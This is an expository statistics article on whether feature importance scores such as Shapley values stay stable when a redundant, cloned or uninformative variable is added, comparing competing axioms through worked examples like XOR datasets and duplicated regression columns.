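# Stability of feature importance when a redundant or uninformative variable is added

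## What it means for a variable to add no information

Feature importance methods score each input variable in a dataset by how much it matters for predicting some quantity, called the target. For example, a hospital might keep a table with one row per patient and columns for age, blood pressure and smoking. Each column is a feature, and the target might be whether the patient has a stroke within ten years. An importance method computes the scores from this table, often using a prediction model fitted to it.

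Statisticians have never agreed on how to compute feature importance scores. *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method* (Pries, Berkelmans and colleagues, 2023) collects 468 variants and points out that a feature's true importance is usually unknown, so a method's scores can't simply be checked against the right answers. Instead, one can change the data in a way whose effect seems obvious and see how the scores change. Suppose a hospital's stroke data already include blood pressure, and the hospital adds it again in different units. The copy adds no information about strokes, so one would expect the total importance of the existing features to stay the same, but many methods change it. "No new information" needs an exact definition before we call this a defect, because the phrase covers conditions that behave quite differently.

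### The value of a set of features

Features often work in combination, so most of the theory starts from sets of features. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) describes two steps for computing most scores that do not depend on one type of model. First, a value function, v(S), gives every subset S of the features a value that measures how well S predicts the target. Then a formula turns those values into a score for each feature.

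Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, give a general recipe:

v(S) = (lowest expected error without any features) − (lowest expected error using only S)

With squared error, the best guess for a target y without features is its average, and the expected error is the variance of y. Dividing v(S) by that variance gives R², the share of variance explained, which runs from 0 to 1. Another common choice is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing S reduces uncertainty about the target. Pries and colleagues use a third measure, based on how far the target's probability distribution moves, on average, when someone learns S.

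Catav and colleagues require that a value function v equal 0 for the empty set and never decrease when a feature is added. The second requirement holds if v measures the performance of the best possible predictor, since that predictor can always ignore a feature. It may not hold if v measures the performance of a model trained on a few hundred rows.

Whether a variable adds information depends on the choice of v. For example, a variable might separate calm days on a stock market from volatile ones but give no hint of direction. Adding it leaves R² unchanged, because the best guess for the day's return is the same on both kinds of day, but it raises mutual information, because the spread of likely returns differs. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) states that if the error measure is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities minimise it, then v(S) equals the value of the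 full set exactly when the target is independent of the left-out features given S. Squared error meets this condition for a yes-or-no target, because the average of a target coded as 0 or 1 is the probability of a 1.

### Describing the data or describing a model

These value functions describe the data, or the process behind it, rather than a particular fitted model. Many popular scores describe one model, and Catav and colleagues argue that scores for the two purposes should behave differently. Their example is a group of genes whose activity is highly correlated. To a scientist studying a disease, the genes carry the same information and are equally important. An engineer checking a model that uses only one of them wants the score to identify only that gene.

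*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes the same distinction using a loan model, where applicants want to know why this model refused them, and a biological dataset, where researchers want to find an underlying causal relationship.

Scores can also be global, covering the whole dataset, or local, covering a single prediction, and this distinction is independent of the first. The refused applicant wants a local score that describes the model. A radiologist who wants to know which part of a scan shows a tumour also needs a local score, but one that describes the patient, with the model used only as a tool. The scientist and the engineer above need global scores.

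### Kinds of added variable

A new variable Z is *redundant* if it is an exact function of the existing features F. Adding Z then leaves the lowest achievable error unchanged, because any predictor that uses F and Z can be replaced by one that uses only F and computes Z from it. In symbols, v(F ∪ {Z}) = v(F).

Z is *uninformative* if it adds nothing to any subset S of F, including the empty set, so that v(S ∪ {Z}) = v(S). Pries and colleagues call this null-independence, after the "null player" of game theory, who contributes nothing to any team.

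| Added variable | Exact function of F? | Adds to the full set? | Adds to some smaller set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | yes | no | no |
| Noise independent of all features and the target together | no | no | no |
| A clone (exact copy) of an informative feature | yes | no | yes |
| A function of several features | yes | no | usually |
| A variable that reveals a target F already determines | sometimes | no | yes |

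A variable can add no information to the full set of features and still add information to a smaller set. The clearest example is a clone, which adds to any set that lacks the original exactly what the original would have added. Functions of several features behave similarly, though less neatly. Body mass index is redundant in a table that has height and weight, but when only weight is available, it supplies the height.

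A parcel's postal surcharge follows exactly from its weight and size. If a dataset for predicting the surcharge already has both, a column with the surcharge itself is redundant, even though it predicts the surcharge perfectly on its own. Pries and colleagues call such a variable fully informative. A scan of the receipt, which shows the surcharge and the clerk's name, is not redundant in the exact sense, because nobody can compute the clerk's name from weight and size. But the scan still adds no information about the surcharge beyond what weight and size provide.

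Features related through added noise also belong to this wider class. Zheng and Raskutti use a chain in which X2 is X1 plus noise, X3 is X2 plus new noise, and the target is X3 plus new noise. X1 and each noise term have a variance of 1. X1 alone accounts for 1 of the target's total variance of 4, X2 alone for 2, and X3 alone for 3. Given X3, X1 and X2 add no information about the target. Zheng and Raskutti call every such feature "redundant", whether or not it is an exact function of the others, but the word's meaning varies between papers.

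Adding a clone also changes how the feature it copies is classified. Feature-selection researchers call a feature strongly relevant if it provides information about the target that no other feature provides. They call it weakly relevant if it adds information to some smaller sets of the other features but not to all of them together. *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) describes a weakly relevant feature's information as fully redundant with the full set. A strongly relevant feature therefore becomes weakly relevant when its clone is added, even though its relation to the target is unchanged.

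### Why a variable unrelated to the target can still inform

A new column can have no relation to the target on its own and still add information when combined with another column. The standard example is XOR ("exclusive or"). Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin flips, coded 0 and 1, and let the target be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The target is 1 half the time whether X1 is 0 or 1, so v({X1}) = 0, and likewise v({X2}) = 0. Together the two flips determine the target, so v({X1, X2}) = 1, whether v is R², mutual information in bits or the measure of Pries and colleagues.

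In this dataset, X2 is independent of both the target and X1, the only other feature. X1 alone gives no information about the target, but adding X2 determines it completely. Pries and colleagues use this dataset to prove that a variable can be independent of the target and still be informative. The converse does hold, because a variable that adds no information to any set of features adds none to the empty set, and is therefore independent of the target.

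Ordinary measurement error can produce the same effect as XOR. Suppose a sensor reading is the true signal plus an error of equal variance, the target is the true signal, and a technician then adds a column recording the error. The new column has no relation to the target, but subtracting it from the reading recovers the signal and raises R² from ½ to 1. This is why the noise in the table above has to be independent of the features and the target jointly. It also means that a brute-force check has to cover every subset of the features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. Zheng and Raskutti base their selection method on the assumption that a variable which adds nothing to one set adds nothing to any larger set, an assumption that both XOR and the sensor example violate.

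The argument about redundant variables assumed that the predictor could be any function of the columns. The XOR example also shows that a column can add no information and still be very useful to a restricted type of model. If v(S) is the R² of an ordinary linear regression, the two coin flips together have value 0, because neither correlates with the target. Adding the product X1·X2, which is a function of the existing columns, raises the R² from 0 to 1, because the target equals X1 + X2 − 2·X1·X2.

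### A linear example with a clone

A simpler dataset is enough for most purposes. Let y = X1 + X2, where the two inputs are independent and each has variance 1. With R² as the value function, each feature alone has value ½ and the pair has value 1. (Mutual information is awkward here because, if the inputs are continuous, the pair provides infinitely many bits of information about y.) Now add a copy of the first feature, X3 = X1. X3 alone has value ½, X1 and X3 together still have value ½, X2 and X3 together have value 1, and the full set still has value 1.

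Now refit a linear model to the three columns. X2 gets weight 1. The weights on X1 and X3 can be any two numbers that sum to 1, since on every row the two columns hold the same value. Three choices are worth keeping in mind:

| Weights on X1 and X3 | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights | Prediction if X1 = 1 but X2 = X3 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½) | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
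| (5, −4) | 9 | 41 | 5 |

The models give the same predictions whenever X3 equals X1. Their predictions differ greatly on rows where X3 does not equal X1, as the last column shows, and some methods for explaining a fitted model create such rows.

The weights depend on the fitting procedure. Several common procedures lead to the even split, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. The least-squares example in *Linear Models*, part of the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, has two identical columns and returns a weight of 0.5 for each. Gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, also reaches the even split if it starts from zero, because identical columns produce identical steps and the two weights stay equal. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) contains a proof that gradient descent started from zero converges to the solution of smallest norm.

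Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights, also splits weight evenly between identical columns. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove that this happens under any strictly convex penalty, because averaging two unequal weights lowers the penalty without changing the predictions. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* repeats a rule that k identical columns each get 1/k of the weight one of them would get alone, but this is exact only as the penalty shrinks to zero. In scikit-learn's own ridge example, a single column would get a weight of 0.543, so the rule would give two identical columns 0.271 each, but they get 0.345. Splitting a weight lowers its squared penalty, so the pair gets more total weight than a single column would, and adding the duplicate slightly changes the model's predictions.

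Software that discards the surplus column typically gives the weighting (1, 0). *Degenerate design matrices* works through an example in the statistical language R, where the standard function for linear models keeps the first of two identical columns and returns "NA" for the second, so the order of the columns determines which feature appears to matter. Ripley (2002) noted in *option singular.ok = TRUE in fuction lm* that the corresponding function in the related language S will not fit such a model by default.

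The lasso, which penalises the sum of absolute weights, can also give (1, 0), apart from some shrinkage. Its penalty is the same for every split with no negative weight, and Zou and Hastie show that all of those splits are equally good solutions. Which one is returned depends on the algorithm. For example, scikit-learn's LassoLars returns (0.6, 0) on two identical columns. Kremers (2024) points out in *Lasso and Ridge, Model and Coefficient stability* that repeating a predictor does not change the lasso's predictions, though it may change the individual weights.

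Both penalties rule out (5, −4), but fitting without a penalty can produce it. Kempe and Rosenberg (2019), in *Lasso, Ridge, and Elastic Net*, include a similar pair, (−1, 5), among the equally accurate solutions for a feature and its duplicate. Gradient descent reaches (5, −4) if it starts at (4.5, −4.5), for example. As *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) explains, gradient descent doesn't change any part of the starting weights that has no effect on predictions for the training data. Here, that part is the difference of 9 between the two weights.

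Near-copies are the more likely cause of unstable weights in practice. Suppose X3 is X1 plus a measurement error with standard deviation 0.025, the target contains noise with standard deviation 1, and there are 100 rows. The standard error of the least-squares weight on X3 is then about 4. If the true weights on X1 and X3 are 1 and 0, estimates of 5 and −4 are one standard error away, and a fresh sample could just as easily give −3 and 4.

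## The stability requirement and why its versions conflict

The usual argument for stability treats importance as credit for predicting the target. Pries and colleagues reason that if a new variable adds nothing to the information the features jointly provide about the target, the total credit stays the same, because only new information would justify increasing it. There is no reason to decrease it either, since the full set of features predicts the target exactly as well as before.

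This argument assumes that scores are shares of a fixed amount. Some methods guarantee this through a property called efficiency, which requires the scores to sum to v(F), the value of the full feature set. If v(F ∪ {Z}) = v(F), an efficient method gives the same total before and after adding Z. But a score can also measure each feature by itself. Adding a second accurate thermometer doesn't make the first one less accurate, so the first one's accuracy score shouldn't fall, and the total need not stay the same. Much of the disagreement about clones is between people with these two ideas of a score.

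### Four versions of the requirement

Write φ(i) for the score of feature i in the original dataset, and φ′(i) for its score after someone adds the variable Z. "The importance stays the same" can then mean four things:

| Version | What must hold after Z joins the features F |
|---|---|
| Stable total | φ′ summed over F and Z equals φ summed over F |
| Stable original total | φ′ summed over F alone equals φ summed over F |
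| Stable individual scores | φ′(i) = φ(i) for every feature i in F |
| Stable group scores | if Z is a clone of j, then φ′(j) + φ′(Z) = φ(j), and φ′(i) = φ(i) for every other i |

If individual scores are stable, the original total is stable, and if group scores are stable, the total is stable. The reverse is not true in either case, because credit can move between features without changing the sum. In the hospital example, expecting the existing features to keep their total importance when a second blood pressure column is added means expecting a stable original total.

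Pries and colleagues state the stable total as a corollary of efficiency. It applies to any variable that adds nothing to the full set, so it covers clones, other redundant variables and the scanned postal receipt.

Catav and colleagues call the stability of individual scores "duplication invariance", meaning that removing a duplicate feature leaves all the remaining scores unchanged. They prove this for their own score, marginal contribution importance, which is the largest amount a feature adds to any set of features. In *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023) make the property an axiom and extend it from duplicates to every redundant variable. They argue that a duplicate does not change how the data relate to the target or give features a new way to combine. They trace the idea to "group size invariance" in Toloşi and Lengauer (2011), under which the size of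 a group of correlated features should not affect its members' scores.

A one-sided form of stable group scores comes from research on markets for training data. In these markets, a participant might submit the same data under several false identities to collect more money. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, call a payment rule replication robust if the copies together never earn more than the original did. They apply the same condition to features, so a feature and its redundant copy should together receive no more importance than the feature received alone.

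Uninformative variables cause no conflict between these versions. If Z scores zero, the total is the same with or without Z's score, so keeping every earlier score unchanged satisfies all the versions. If Z adds nothing to any set, then v(S ∪ {Z, i}) − v(S ∪ {Z}) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), so feature i contributes the same amount whether or not Z is present. A score computed from those contributions, such as their maximum, therefore does not change.

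### The conflict over clones

Suppose a dataset has one feature, X, which determines the target and has a score of 1. If a clone, C, is added, the two columns are interchangeable. Most theories of importance require symmetry, meaning that interchangeable features receive equal scores.

- With symmetry and a stable total, the two equal scores must sum to 1, so X and C get ½ each.
- With symmetry and stable individual scores, X keeps its 1, so C must get 1 as well, and the total is 2.

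Symmetry, a stable total and stable individual scores can't all hold when a feature with a non-zero score is cloned, even in larger datasets. If every earlier feature keeps its score and the total doesn't change, the clone's score must be zero. Symmetry requires the clone and the feature it copies to have the same score, so the original feature's score must also have been zero.

Weakening the individual version to require only that the original features' total importance stay the same doesn't resolve the conflict here. If the total including the clone must also stay the same, the clone gets zero importance, and by symmetry so does X. X's lost importance would then have to go to other original features, but this dataset has none.

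Requiring only that scores never fall doesn't help either. Catav and colleagues take as an axiom that removing features can't raise the scores of the rest, so adding a feature can't lower any score. X then keeps at least 1, C gets at least 1, and the total is at least 2. Pries and colleagues instead use a cloned feature to show that adding a variable can lower a score, and they prove that cloning never raises the original's score under their method. They consider a drop natural because the information becomes less valuable once it is common knowledge.

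Redundant variables that are not clones create another conflict, unrelated to symmetry or the total. Let the target equal X1, let X2 be an unrelated coin flip, and add the redundant variable Z = X1 XOR X2. Before Z is added, X2 adds nothing to any set and should score zero. Afterwards, X2 and Z together determine the target, although neither predicts it alone. Pries and colleagues hold that a feature should score above zero if it adds information to some set, but the axiom of Janssen and colleagues keeps X2 at zero. The argument that no new combinations become available is therefore correct for clones but not for all redundant variables.

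### Ways out

Someone who accepts the proof has to give up one of its assumptions. The options are easiest to compare on a dataset where features work in combination. Let the target be A XOR B, where A and B are independent coin flips, and let C be a clone of B. The table uses the Shapley value, which is a feature's average gain in v when features join one at a time in random order, and several alternatives to it:

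| Score | A, B before | A, B, C after | Total before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | ½, ½ | ⅔, ⅙, ⅙ | 1, 1 |
| Shapley value, using only orders with B before C | ½, ½ | ⅔, ⅓, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Largest gain over any set | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 3 |
| Banzhaf value (average gain over all sets of other features) | ½, ½ | ¾, ¼, ¼ | 1, 1¼ |
| Shapley value, with B and C as a single player | ½, ½ | ½ for A, ½ for the pair | 1, 1 |

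**Dropping symmetry.** In the one-feature dataset, giving X a score of 1 and its clone 0 satisfies all four versions of stability. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues for this kind of allocation when the causes are known. If one feature is the causal ancestor of another and determines it exactly, a user may prefer a sparser explanation that credits only the ancestor. The method averages each feature's gains over selected orders of the features, such as those in which causes come before effects.

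Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) write in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that a fully redundant descendant then gets zero and leaves the remaining scores unchanged. It does get zero, but whether the other scores stay unchanged depends on how the orders are weighted. In the XOR dataset, three orders place B before C: ABC, BAC and BCA. If they count equally, A completes the pair in two of the three, so its score rises from ½ to ⅔. Keeping C last in every order would restore the original scores.

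The larger difficulty is that it is impossible to tell from the data which of two identical columns is the original. Without causal knowledge, the choice may depend on column order, as in the R example, and Pries and colleagues can find no argument for letting order matter. Kumar and colleagues consider the sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation. Janssen and colleagues want symmetry because a feature that a predictor can do without may still be part of the true causal mechanism. Symmetry remains a common requirement. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), for example, has an axiom that an explanation must not systematically favour one of two perfectly redundant features.

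Catav and colleagues keep symmetry and individual scores but give up efficiency. They instead prove that the scores of any set of features sum to at least the value of that set. The scores therefore no longer divide a fixed total. If X alone determines the target and has nine clones, each of the ten columns scores 1, and the total is 10. Adding the clones leaves X's score unchanged but lowers its percentage of the total from 100% to 10%.

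If the copies share the credit, symmetry and the total are preserved, but the copies' combined score may differ from the original's. Kumar and colleagues work this out for features A and B and a copy of B, using Shapley values for a fitted model. If B adds g₀ on its own and g₁ once A is known, its score before the copy is added is ½g₀ + ½g₁. Afterwards, B and its copy together get ⅔g₀ + ⅓g₁, which equals B's earlier score only if g₀ = g₁.

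The weight shifts towards g₀ because the earlier of two copies tends to arrive sooner than a single feature would. Whether this raises the copies' joint Shapley value depends on how the features combine. Han and colleagues prove that under diminishing returns, where a feature adds less the more features are already present, the joint value never falls below the original feature's. In their example, a player adds on average 3, 2 or 1 when zero, one or two others are present, and its Shapley value of 2 grows to 7/3 when it splits in two. In the XOR dataset, B adds nothing if it arrives before its partner, so its value of ½ shrinks to a joint value of ⅓ for its two copies.

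Han and colleagues prove that the Banzhaf value exactly preserves the pair's joint score when there is a single copy. But their formula implies that k copies multiply the joint score by (k + 1)/2ᵏ, so two copies reduce it to ¾ of its original value and three copies reduce it to half. Other features' scores can also change. In the table, A's score rises from ½ to ¾ because more of the sets now contain B or its clone.

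**Scoring groups.** If B and C enter as a single player, the group has the same value as B in every combination, so the other features' scores don't change. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) describes a generalised Shapley value for such groups that is efficient and symmetric between groups, and notes that the grouping is already known in many economic applications. Software can find groups of exact clones by comparing columns. It's less clear how to group features with a correlation of 0.9, or whether body mass index belongs with height or with weight.

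The grouping can also affect decisions. Kumar and colleagues imagine a sensitive feature and a non-sensitive one that matches it perfectly. Two fairness audits of effectively the same model could produce different numbers if only one auditor counts the second feature as a separate player.

### Which version is right

Catav and colleagues would say that whether redundant features should share importance depends on who uses the scores. For their scientist, who studies a disease through correlated genes or proteins, sharing is misleading. In their example, the features are three independent coin flips, and the target is true if f1 is true and at least one of f2 and f3 is. With mutual information as the value function, the Shapley values are 0.65 for f1 and 0.15 for each of the others. After three copies of f1 are added, f1 has 0.15, while f2 and f3 have 0.18 each and now rank highest. Similarly,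 if a scientist suspected one mechanism and therefore measured many proteins that it drives, each protein would appear less important than before. This is a strong argument for stable individual scores, at least when the goal is to choose which proteins to study.

Stability matters less for their engineer's question. If the engineer adds a column but keeps the old model, the model doesn't use the new column, so that column scores zero and the other scores stay the same. If the engineer refits the model, the new model may use the clone instead of the original, and a score that moves to the clone then describes the new model correctly.

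Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, also want to learn about the world rather than a model, but they propose a different requirement. Their "minimal axiom" requires a feature to score zero if and only if it is independent of the target given all the other features, so a feature gets a nonzero score only if it provides information about the target that the other features don't.

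They object that Shapley values violate the minimal axiom. In their example, the target depends only on X0, and a second feature, X1, has a correlation of 0.6 with X0. With R² as the value function, X1 alone has value 0.36, so the Shapley values are 0.82 for X0 and 0.18 for X1. The axiom requires zero for X1 because X1 adds nothing once X0 is known.

If a feature were cloned, the axiom would give the original and the copy zero each, because each makes the other unnecessary. The total would fall from 1 to 0, which violates every version of stability. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, and they suggest filtering out repeated features or choosing one to represent each group. This solves the problem only for exact copies. Suppose the target equals X, which has variance 1, and someone adds a copy of X with measurement error of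 standard deviation 0.1. X still has some unique information, so its score must be above zero. But one score that satisfies the axiom, the rise in squared error after dropping X and refitting, falls from 1 to about 0.01.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues don't claim that everyone should discount shared information. For example, floor area and the number of rooms provide overlapping information about a house's price. Someone who wants to know what each contributes uniquely would discount both, while someone who wants to know how well each predicts the price would not.

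Verdinelli and Wasserman (2024), in *Feature Importance*, question whether axioms from game theory are relevant to features. They propose other axioms, including one that requires a feature's score to be the same as if it were independent of the other features, and one that requires the score in a linear model to equal the squared weight. When a feature is cloned, the weights are no longer unique, so the second axiom does not determine the scores. If the original weight was 1, the weights (½, ½) give scores of ¼ and ¼, (1, 0) gives 1 and 0, and (5, −4) gives 25 and 16. Verdinelli and Wasserman call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain" because it introduces other biases, and they recommend a modified score based on leaving features out.

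### Related impossibility theorems

*Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* proves two theorems about incompatible properties, but neither covers adding a variable to a dataset. One theorem, about local and global scores, assumes that the global value of each set of features is the average of its local values, and that each global score is the average of the local scores. These assumptions are incompatible with the axioms of Catav and colleagues, because only the largest gain satisfies those axioms, and the largest gain in averaged values can differ from the average of the largest gains.

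The proof uses a dataset with two rows and two features. The features' largest gains are 1 and 2 in one row and 1 and 1 in the other, which average to 1 and 1.5. (The paper mistakenly prints 1.25 instead of 1.5, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) Averaging the values first gives largest gains of only 0.5 and 1. The example contains no clone, and the number of features never changes. The theorem still matters to anyone who adopts those axioms and so lets the total grow, because they can't also obtain global scores by averaging local ones.

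The other theorem does involve a clone. Two identical features determine the target, and two models predict it perfectly, one using only the first feature and the other only the second. The theorem assumes that a perfect model's scores must equal the data's scores, and that a feature scores zero for any model that doesn't use it. Each feature then scores zero for one of the models, so both must score zero for the data. But the two features have value as a set because they determine the target, and a third assumption requires at least one feature in such a set to have a non-zero score.

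This proof compares data with models for a fixed set of columns, whereas the clone conflict concerns scores before and after a column is added. The proof uses neither symmetry nor a stable total. It shows that Catav and colleagues' scientist and engineer can't always use the same scores, even when the model is perfect.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, build on a similar pair of models. They prove that when features are collinear, no ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable, and complete (ranking every feature). "Stable" here means that the ranking stays the same when the model is retrained with a different random seed. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that failed this test. The result assumes correlations strictly between 0 and 1 and a fixed set of columns, so it doesn't cover clones either.

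One remedy is to average scores over many models and report ties between interchangeable features. If two models each use a different one of two cloned features, their scores are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and averaging gives each clone ½. This restores symmetry between the clones, but each still gets only half the score the feature would have received alone.

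## Shapley values computed from the data

For a dataset F with n features, the formula for the Shapley value, a feature's average gain in v over all joining orders, is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features other than i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, it is ⅓ for the empty set, ⅙ for each single feature and ⅓ for the pair. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule has four properties together: efficiency, symmetry, a zero score for any feature that adds nothing to any set, and additivity, which means that adding two value functions adds their scores.

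If v measures the best achievable prediction, the scores describe the data and no particular model. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) defines importance this way for any measure of predictive performance. The paper's case for doing so is correlation: when two collinear features each predict the target, earlier measures of this kind give both of them zero, while the Shapley value gives both the same positive score. (SHAP, a popular way to explain fitted models, uses the same formula with a model's output in place of v.)

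As the features join in any given order, v goes from 0 to v(F), so their gains sum to v(F). A feature's Shapley value is its average gain over all orders, so the Shapley values also sum to v(F), which is the efficiency property. Their total therefore stays the same whenever a new variable Z adds nothing to the full set.

When Z adds nothing to the full set of features, the total score of the original features falls by exactly the score that Z receives. Because v never decreases when a feature is added, Z scores zero only if it adds nothing to any set. So among variables that add nothing to the full set, only the uninformative ones leave the original total unchanged. The score of a second blood pressure column, for example, comes entirely from the columns that were already in the hospital's table.

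### Uninformative variables

Suppose Z adds nothing to any set of features. Deleting Z from a random order of all the features leaves a random order of the original ones, with every order equally likely. When feature i joins, the features already present are either some set S of original features or S with Z, and i adds the same amount in both cases. Each original feature's average contribution, which is its Shapley value, therefore stays the same, and Z's is zero.

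Game theorists call this property "null player out". *Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries* (2025) lists it among the basic facts about Shapley values. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, use a second formula that makes it almost obvious. Each set of features has a "dividend", the value it adds beyond what its smaller subsets create, and the Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the set's members. In the XOR dataset, the pair of coin flips has a dividend of 1 and each flip gets half. A set that contains an uninformative variable has the same value as it would without that variable, so its dividend is zero and adds nothing to its members' Shapley values.

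A rule can give uninformative variables a zero score and still change the other variables' scores when one is added. Kępczyński and Skibski mention a rule that uses the Shapley value when the number of players is odd and the Banzhaf value when it is even. Suppose the target is whether the sum of three coin flips is odd, so the flips predict it only when all three are known. Under that rule each flip scores ⅓. Adding a column of pure noise brings the number of players to four, so the rule switches to the Banzhaf value. Each flip then scores ¼, because it improves the prediction for only one of the four subsets of the other flips, the one containing both.

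An uninformative feature can also gain importance when a redundant variable is added. In the earlier example, the target equals X1, X2 is an unrelated coin flip, and the added variable is Z = X1 XOR X2. Before the addition, X1 scores 1 and X2 scores 0. Afterwards, in one of the six orders (Z, X2, X1), adding X2 determines the target before X1 is added, so X2 scores ⅙. Z also scores ⅙, by symmetry, and X1 drops to ⅔. The total is still 1, but X2 has gained importance even though Z is computed from columns already in the table.

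### What a clone takes from its original

If a clone joins before the original, the original gains nothing when its own turn comes. Only the orders with the original ahead of its clone still count towards its score. Pries and colleagues compare the weights in the formula before and after cloning and find that the gain over a set S keeps a fraction

(n − |S|) / (n + 1)

of its old weight, where n is the number of features before cloning. With ten features, what the original adds on its own keeps 10/11 of its weight, while what it adds to all nine others keeps only 1/11. A feature that predicts well alone therefore loses little from being copied, apart from having to share with nobody in the orders where it comes first. A feature that is useful only as the last piece of a combination loses nearly everything.

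The clone and the original have the same score, so their combined weight is twice the fraction. This doubled fraction is above 1 when S contains fewer than half of the other features and below 1 when S contains more than half. An exact formula in Han and colleagues has the same turning point and explains their result about diminishing returns.

A column that determines the target affects every other feature the way a clone affects its original, because a feature added after it contributes nothing. Seiler, Mase and Owen (2021), in *What makes you unique?*, derive the same fraction for a "database key", such as a row number. Their value function measures how many bits a set of columns contributes to identifying a person in a table, and a key alone identifies everyone. The postal surcharge column works the same way. In the XOR dataset, adding a redundant column that contains the target reduces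 each coin flip's Shapley value from ½ to ⅙, and the new column receives ⅔.

### Copies of one of two features

The effect on the *other* features is easiest to see with two features. Suppose feature 1 appears in m identical columns and feature 2 in one. Feature 2 comes first of the m + 1 columns with probability 1/(m + 1), and then it gains v(2). In all other orders at least one copy of feature 1 is already present, and feature 2 gains v(1,2) − v(1). Its score is therefore

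φ(2) = v(2)/(m + 1) + [m/(m + 1)] · [v(1,2) − v(1)]

By efficiency, the copies of feature 1 together receive the rest, v(1,2) − φ(2), and by symmetry they split it equally. When each feature has one column, feature 2's score is the plain average of what it adds alone and what it adds to feature 1. Copying feature 1 gives more weight to what feature 2 adds to feature 1. Seiler and colleagues get the same result for two copies, where the weights change from ½ and ½ to ⅓ and ⅔. They suggest email addresses and mobile numbers as a realistic case, since the two may match almost one to one in a table of transactions.

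In the table below, feature 1 is always the one that gets copied, and its score is the sum over all its copies.

| Dataset | v(1), v(2), v(1,2) | Scores with one column each | After one clone | With ever more clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two independent inputs | ½, ½, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| XOR of two coin flips | 0, 0, 1 | ½, ½ | ⅓, ⅔ | 0, 1 |
| Two identical features | 1, 1, 1 | ½, ½ | ⅔, ⅓ | 1, 0 |
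| Weaker feature correlated 0.6 with the one that determines the target | 0.36, 1, 1 | 0.18, 0.82 | 0.24, 0.76 | 0.36, 0.64 |

For a sum of independent inputs, feature 2 adds ½ of the variance whether or not feature 1 is present, so copying feature 1 can't change feature 2's score. The two copies of feature 1 split its ½ and get ¼ each, so the group scores are stable in this case.

In the XOR dataset, cloning one flip gives each of the two copies a Shapley value of ⅙ and the uncopied flip ⅔. It receives the whole value whenever at least one copy comes before it, which happens in four of the six orderings of the columns. The two flips are equally useful for predicting the target, yet the uncopied one now scores four times as much as each copy.

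Identical features have the opposite effect on the scores. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) describes a market in which, for example, shops sell records of their foot traffic to logistics companies that want to forecast demand. The market pays each seller according to how much their data improve the forecast. If sellers A and B offer identical features, each receives half of the payment. If A lists the same feature again under another name, the payment is split equally among three identical features, so A receives ⅔ and B ⅓, although the forecast is no better. A second extra copy would raise A's share to ¾, and B could get back to half only by making as many copies as A.

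The gain to A is largest for the first copy (⅙, then 1/12, then 1/20), and Han and colleagues prove that this holds in general under diminishing returns. They also show that as the number of copies grows, the copies' combined score approaches v(1), the feature's worth alone. This limit is zero for a coin flip in the XOR dataset. In the last row of the table, someone who prefers the weaker feature can raise its score from 0.18 to nearly 0.36 by copying its column.

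### Copies among many features

With more than two features, the same argument works if the random order comes from random arrival times. Let each feature arrive at a moment drawn evenly between 0 and 1. If feature k arrives at time t, each other feature is already there with probability t, independently of the rest. The Shapley value of k is then the integral, from t = 0 to 1, of its expected gain over the features present at time t. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out this form, which is due to the game theorist Guillermo Owen. As *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) explains, it agrees with the original formula because of a standard identity, the Beta integral, which turns the factorial weights into an integral over t:

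∫ tˢ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ dt = s! (n − 1 − s)! / n!

Now clone feature i and ask what happens to some other feature k, which arrives at time t. The clone makes a difference to k only if the clone has arrived and the original has not, and the probability of that is t(1 − t). In that case k joins a set that effectively contains i, where without the clone it would have joined one that doesn't. If S is the set of remaining features present, k's gain changes by

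Δ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, k}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {k}) + v(S)

This quantity is the interaction of i and k given S. It is positive if the two are worth more together than separately, and negative if they overlap. Averaging over S and integrating over the arrival time gives the full effect of one clone:

change in φ(k) = ∫ t(1 − t) · E[Δ(S)] dt, where each feature other than i and k is in S with probability t

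When a feature is cloned, the Shapley values of features that complement it rise, and those of features that can substitute for it fall. The total is fixed, so the combined score of the original and its clone falls by any net gain among the other features and rises by any net loss. A feature that doesn't interact with the cloned one keeps its score.

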